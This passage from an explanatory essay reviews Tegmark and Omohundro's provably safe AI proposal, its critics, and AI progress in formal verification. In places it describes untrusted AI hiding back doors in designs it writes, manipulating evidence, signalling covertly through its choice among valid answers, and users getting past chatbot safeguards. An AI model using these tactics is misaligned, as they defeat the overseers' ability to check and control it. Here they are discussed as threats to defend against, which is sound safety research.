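3. The proof checker examines every step of the proof. It also confirms that the conclusion is about this sequence and this list, so that nobody can attach a valid proof of something else.
4. If all the checks succeed, the hardware releases the sequence to the part of the machine that assembles DNA. If any check fails, the machine makes nothing.

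With a rule this simple, the machine could look up the 851 stretches itself. Proof becomes more useful if the rule also covers what a customer could make by joining fragments from separate orders. Twenty fragments can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion ways, far too many to test one at a time. But if every fragment is longer than 50 letters, no stretch of 50 can cross more than one join, so it is enough to check the fragments and the 380 ways of putting one directly after another. An AI can find this argument and write it out as a proof, and the machine only has to check the proof.

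If one of the stretches is on the list, the statement that the sequence complies is false, so even a superintelligent AI can't produce a valid proof of it. The machine will also reject a safe sequence if nobody has proved that it complies. But a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list would pass. Tegmark and Omohundro envisioned a far stricter rule for the design stage, where software would have to prove that a design is safe for humans. Omohundro has also suggested a simpler rule, under which synthesis machines would accept a signature from a secure government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research.

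An attacker might ignore the contract and break into the machine. Secure hardware can use sensors to detect this and then delete its cryptographic keys, after which it can't authorize anything. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that some machines should also destroy any dangerous material inside them. They recognized that attackers could exploit such defences to disable machines, and that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device.

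The 2013 caution about physical systems applies here. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that it would be "provably physically impossible" to violate a contract, but their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the errors in models of hardware and proving that sensors would detect every possible physical attack. They therefore hoped to make violations impossible but had not shown how.

### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

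Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write both the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification. When a host on StarTalk likened this to asking an AI to design its own prison cell, Omohundro agreed. He said an agent might well hide a back door in the design, and that mathematical proof was the way to get guarantees about the result.

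This division of labour is possible because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are 2⁴⁰ strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion, and a blind search might have to try nearly all of them. Checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cited a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python. Omohundro later cited a 708-line version, which is still short enough for a person to read in full.

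An AI can make the search much easier by splitting a proof in two. If it can find a suitable halfway point in the 40-symbol proof, it has two proofs of 20 symbols to find separately:

2²⁰ + 2²⁰ = 2,097,152

2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

The split search covers about 524,000 times fewer strings. This excludes the work of finding the halfway point, which must be a statement provable in 20 symbols that leads to the conclusion in another 20. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at suggesting such statements. Good programmers already divide large programs into parts and have informal reasons to think each part works. An AI could organize a formal proof around the same parts.

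A user has to trust more than the checker's 300 lines, because other software and a chip have to run them. Omohundro had discussed this problem in 2013. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had shown that someone can tamper with a compiler, the program that translates source code for a machine, so that it inserts a back door into a program whose source code is flawless. Omohundro proposed that people write and check a small proof checker directly for each kind of machine, then use it to establish trust in the more complicated layers above.

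### From neural networks to verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme would generally not be neural networks, a view they called controversial. They reasoned that the inner workings of language models seem far too messy for formal verification.

They still wanted to use neural networks to discover algorithms. Training improves a network step by step by calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect its errors, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. This advantage no longer matters after training, and they expected ordinary software to run the same algorithm about as efficiently. As evidence that it might even do better, they cited a finding that neural networks do worse than older methods at tasks such as estimating values between known data points. Those tasks are very different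 from what a language model does, so the claim remains speculative for the systems that worried them most.

They described two ways to get from a network to verified code. A language model could write the code itself, and eventually the proof too, much as a physicist can write equations for a falling ball. But a model might need human-level intelligence to turn everything it has learned into code, in which case the method would arrive only after the systems it was supposed to make safe. Alternatively, another AI could study the trained network from outside. It would have access to the strength of every connection and the activity of every artificial neuron, so it may be able to work out the algorithm and rewrite it in a form that is easier to verify.

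Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, described a small example from his work with Ziming Liu. They trained a neural network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to extract the algorithm it had learned as Python code. Using Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, they proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof was easier because addition has a short, exact specification, which much of what a chatbot does lacks. Tegmark thought that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, so the algorithms that need proofs might be only a small part of it. Tegmark (2025), in another talk called *Provably Safe AI*, still presented as a conjecture the idea that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code.

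### Reasons for urgency

Developers can train their own models to refuse harmful requests, but they can't control what others do with a copy. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) leaked within a week. They also cited a theoretical result by Yotam Wolf and colleagues that if training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, malicious users can still find prompts that bring it out.

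If the most powerful chips ran only proof-carrying code, a leaked or altered model could not run on them without the right proof. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted global standards that every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to follow. They compared the scheme to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would come first, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

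Some of their suggestions for chips resemble the properties that Omohundro wanted to prove in 2011. A chip could block a program from running after an expiry date or outside a permitted area. It could also require a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea they got from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If each token lasted an hour, a regulator could stop issuing them, and every system that depended on them would shut down within an hour. The chip would impose the limits on resources and the guarantee of shutdown, which in 2011 were properties of the program.

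Tegmark and Omohundro also thought that time was short. When they wrote, the median forecasts on the website Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence were 2027 and 2032, depending on the definition. A few years earlier, the forecasts had been several decades away. They cited an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research in 2023, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery.

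Progress in automated proof gave Tegmark and Omohundro some hope. In 2020 a system from OpenAI proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems, and in 2022 one from Meta proved 82.6%. People had already proved these theorems, and proving that a large program is safe is a different task, so the figures are better evidence of rapid improvement than of readiness for that task. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI could not yet fully automate the code verification they needed, but they expected that it soon would.

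In the paper, the threat comes mainly from malicious people and hostile AI, and the drives are secondary. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the paper, *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), lists the drives among its topics, along with provable contracts and tamper-proof hardware. Omohundro explicitly connected the drives to provable safety in *Regulating AGI*, where he contrasted uncontrolled agents that have the drives with AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players. AlphaGo also pursues a goal, but it poses no danger to people because it can only make moves on a Go board. He wanted to similarly limit what more general agents can do in the world.

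## Whether provable safety is feasible, and whether it is the only path

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The title of the 2023 paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro argue for this in four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
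2. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find the violation, and will exploit it if the AI or whoever controls it is malicious.
4. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.

A "model" here is any situation that fits the axioms. The second step holds for a finite machine if the axioms describe it completely. In principle, one could check every state the machine can reach. If any state is unsafe, that is the violation, and if none is, the full list is a proof of safety. But if the axioms are incomplete, a proof may be missing because of a gap in the description, even when the system is safe. Suppose the axioms for a lock leave out the weight of its bolt. Some models will then contain a weightless bolt that floats open, so the lock can't be proved secure, although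 no real lock fails that way.

A proof may also exist but be impossible to find. A memory of only 51 bytes has 2⁴⁰⁸ possible states, more than the number of operations Omohundro thinks the visible universe can have performed. Good design can make much shorter proofs possible, but failing to find one shows that a system is unsafe only if the search was exhaustive. The specification also has to match exactly what people need, because a safe system will fail one that is too strict and a dangerous system will pass one that is too loose.

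The third step has a similar weakness, because a violation can exist without anyone being able to find it. Provable contracts rely on digital signatures, and anyone who guesses a 128-bit signing key can forge a signature. Forgery therefore can't be proved impossible, but a single guess has only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. People instead need a proof that forgery is extremely unlikely. Omohundro acknowledged in 2024 that even this usually depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

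Tegmark and Omohundro also make an argument that doesn't depend on Gödel. A system might be safe even if nobody has proved it, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which a hostile AI could manipulate. This argument is more persuasive, but it shows only that certainty requires proof, which leaves open other paths to safety. Even that certainty covers only the machine as described, and an adversary can tamper with the evidence that a real machine matches its description.

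Omohundro later made a more modest claim. He wrote in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe", which is easier to defend than the claim that it must be unsafe.

### What people would have to specify

Critics soon objected that nobody can define "virus", let alone "terrorist" or "help", as a mathematical property of an AI's inputs and outputs. Even "dog" is too hard to define this way. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image consists of 3,145,728 colour values, and nobody knows how to write a formula that determines from those values whether the image contains a dog. The best available function is a trained neural network, so a specification that used it would be as hard to understand as the system it was meant to check.

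Omohundro replied that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, a program should not read outside its own memory, expose private data or run forever by mistake, and these rules suit nearly all software. For dangerous equipment, he would start with digital versions of rules that people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. In 2025 he added that he and Tegmark had only ever meant DNA synthesis machines to check a list approved by a biosafety board, not to work out which sequences are safe.

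This makes the specification easy, but the proof guarantees only that the machine obeys the board. The larger ambition the critics described does appear in the 2023 paper, which called for design software that produces only what is provably safe for humans.

Coarse rules are also better at protecting a system than at showing that it won't harm others. Proving that attackers can't hijack a program requires its code and a model of what they might send it. Proving that the program's own innocent-looking messages will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's server would require a model of every server it might contact. Omohundro largely avoids this problem by concentrating on infrastructure that a hostile AI can't break into. But an AI might still build its own equipment out of sight, a problem he called "potentially huge". He thought the greatest danger would come before all AI ran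 on proven infrastructure.

### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson wrote one of the two critiques that Ammann considers most substantial. He argued in 2024 that formal verification faces five limitations:

- Proofs about AI in the physical world will cover only rough approximations of its behaviour, over short periods.
- Most of the worst threats are too complex to model.
- Nobody will have detailed enough data about the starting conditions.
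- AI will be able to do the necessary modelling only once it is superintelligent, which is too late.
- Proofs about physical devices will require continual inspection of the devices.

His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

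Biology is even harder. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion much larger cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. Collecting the data is also difficult. Google scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro answered that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life, short of extreme energies and extreme gravity. This doesn't help much on its own, because nobody can calculate from those laws what a human body will do. But he also pointed out that a proof need not simulate anything. Consider a mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its total energy E never changes:

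E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The first term can't be negative, so the distance can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the mass always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point. Omohundro wanted engineers to choose designs that allow this kind of proof. This approach suits locks and chips, but nobody can redesign the human body to make proofs about viruses easier.

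Omohundro also cited bridges, whose designers follow precise rules that an AI could check formally. But those rules are written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer could search for a design that meets every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that current engineering isn't robust against powerful adversaries, and gave the example of Rowhammer attacks, in which a program accesses certain memory cells so often that it flips bits in neighbouring ones. A proof that models memory as perfect ones and zeros doesn't cover the attack, so he wanted the model to include the chip's electrical behaviour.

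### Guaranteed safe AI

Dickson was also responding to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Omohundro and Tegmark. Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. One suggested use is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating a human body, so one commenter accused Dickson of attacking a broader claim than the programme's supporters had made. The accusation is fair for this example, but not for the 2023 paper's demand that new biological designs be provably safe.

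Ammann, another of the 17, replied that the world model can be crude as long as it errs on the side of caution. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. Let R be everything the real system can do, M everything the model allows, and U the set of unsafe outcomes. The argument is then:

if R ⊆ M and M ∩ U = ∅, then R ∩ U = ∅

If the model includes everything that can really happen, and nothing in the model is unsafe, then nothing unsafe can really happen. A verifier can prove that nothing in the model is unsafe, but people have to use physics and measurement to determine whether the model includes everything that can really happen.

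Ammann applied this to viruses. She argued that you can show a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair would let the virus in. This method would also reject some useful gene therapies. It takes far less work than simulating a body, but it still needs a reliable way to predict how proteins interact.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require an absolute guarantee. They accept a proof that the AI always meets the specification, a proven upper limit on the probability that it won't, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computing time. When Dickson claimed that supporters were promising failure rates of 0%, Agustín Martinez Suñe cited the probabilistic options. Dickson replied that even a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon would be too high to be interesting.

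The arithmetic supports him. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 300 times will succeed with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To keep the total risk below 1% over a million attempts, the risk of each attempt would have to stay below about 1 in 100 million. Cryptographers design systems with much lower failure probabilities, but nobody has shown that a model of biology can support such low probabilities. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro themselves listed proofs of probability bounds among the unsolved problems.

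Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't assure safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4%. This is a good argument for theory, but it counts against the claim that provable safety is the only path, since engineers made bridges safer without machine-checked proofs. Omohundro's best response is that bridges have not had to withstand superintelligent adversaries.

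### From the proof to the machine

A proof about a design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design. Dickson asked how a user could know that the machine's circuits match the proof and contain no back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Ammann's answer is to use cryptography to tie each proof to a specific system, along with hardware that resists tampering. But a signature shows only who vouched for a machine, not whether it was built correctly. Someone still has to inspect the factory, though that is easier than having every user inspect their own machine.

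If chips run only proven code, developers can't train a new neural network, because training requires running the network before anyone can prove anything about it. Yet the 2023 plan begins with neural networks that discover new algorithms. Instead of proving something about the network, developers could prove that its training environment lets no information out except through a checker. Omohundro described a similar arrangement in 2025, with a proof-checking "gatekeeper" between a language model and the world.

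A clever AI might still hide a message in its choice among several valid solutions. Ammann suggested requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. If k answers are acceptable, it can convey up to log₂(k + 1) bits, so 1,023 acceptable answers would allow a 10-bit message. Most programming tasks have far more correct solutions than that, so the specification would have to rule out nearly all of them.

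### Whether anyone would use it

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing whether software has the properties its authors intended. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but turned down an offer to co-author "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify.

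Omohundro gives the example of a verifier that has to bound x − x, given only that x lies between 0 and 1. The simplest method treats the two x's as unrelated and produces a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Over billions of operations, such errors can make the bounds too wide to be useful. Better methods keep track of how the quantities are related but take more computation. This is why Omohundro relies on gatekeepers instead.

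Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software written by AI will match neural networks at what they do best. If it doesn't, people would keep using the networks, and someone would still have to deal with the risks. He also thinks it is unstable to rely on AI that only answers questions, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that out automatically. Omohundro answered that nobody has to give up machine learning, and that secure infrastructure would constrain the agent. This works if the agent needs access to guarded equipment to do harm, but not if it can do harm just by talking to people.

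Ammann accepts such a limit. She thinks guaranteed safe AI suits electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), which defends more limited uses of these methods, also rejects the idea of writing a specification for alignment and proving an AI "correct". Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters discuss closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and powerful near-future AI when they argue that it is important. This complaint seriously weakens the "only path" claim, because if provable safety doesn't cover systems that talk to people, some other method has to make them safe.

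### The forecast and the results

All these plans assumed that AI would soon become good at writing proofs. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (August 2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected that in about two years AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs. They therefore recommended preparing for such AI tools instead of building large systems with existing ones. Their suggestions included a library of reusable safety specifications, translation between proof languages, a formal model of mechanical engineering, and small demonstrations such as a provably secure camera system. They expected society to demand secure infrastructure only after a serious AI-powered attack, and wanted plans to be ready by then.

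The forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious. In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI also had to write the code, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs.

By October 2026 AI was solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient approximation. The proof came with a version for Lean. OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026) reports that its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves from 1991, and that the proof was in Lean a day later.

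Software verification has advanced too. In "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. People had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. In one example, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

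These are the coarse rules Omohundro recommended, and the results largely answer the doubt that verification would remain too slow and expensive. They do less to answer Dickson, who had already accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with models of the world and specifications. A proof about memory errors requires neither a model of biology nor a definition of harm. Progress is also well behind Goldhaber and Omohundro's hopeful scenario, in which a model released in 2025 would quickly make the world's software vulnerabilities disappear.

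Researchers have fewer results to show for physical systems. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to such a young field, and said that projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, would test the approach.

Hatfield-Dodds had already bet against one possible demonstration, a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked, which was one of the projects Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed. He staked $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000. He wins unless, at the end of 2026, someone has both a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking and at least three working copies of the lock. If the locks exist, they must then survive serious attempts by experts to pick them until the end of 2027.

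Even for a lock, the specification is difficult. One commenter asked whether "picking" would include using an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape. Omohundro suggested keeping the part of the lock that a thief can reach separate from the part that checks the key, so that the thief can learn nothing about the right shape. The supporter who took the bet later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.
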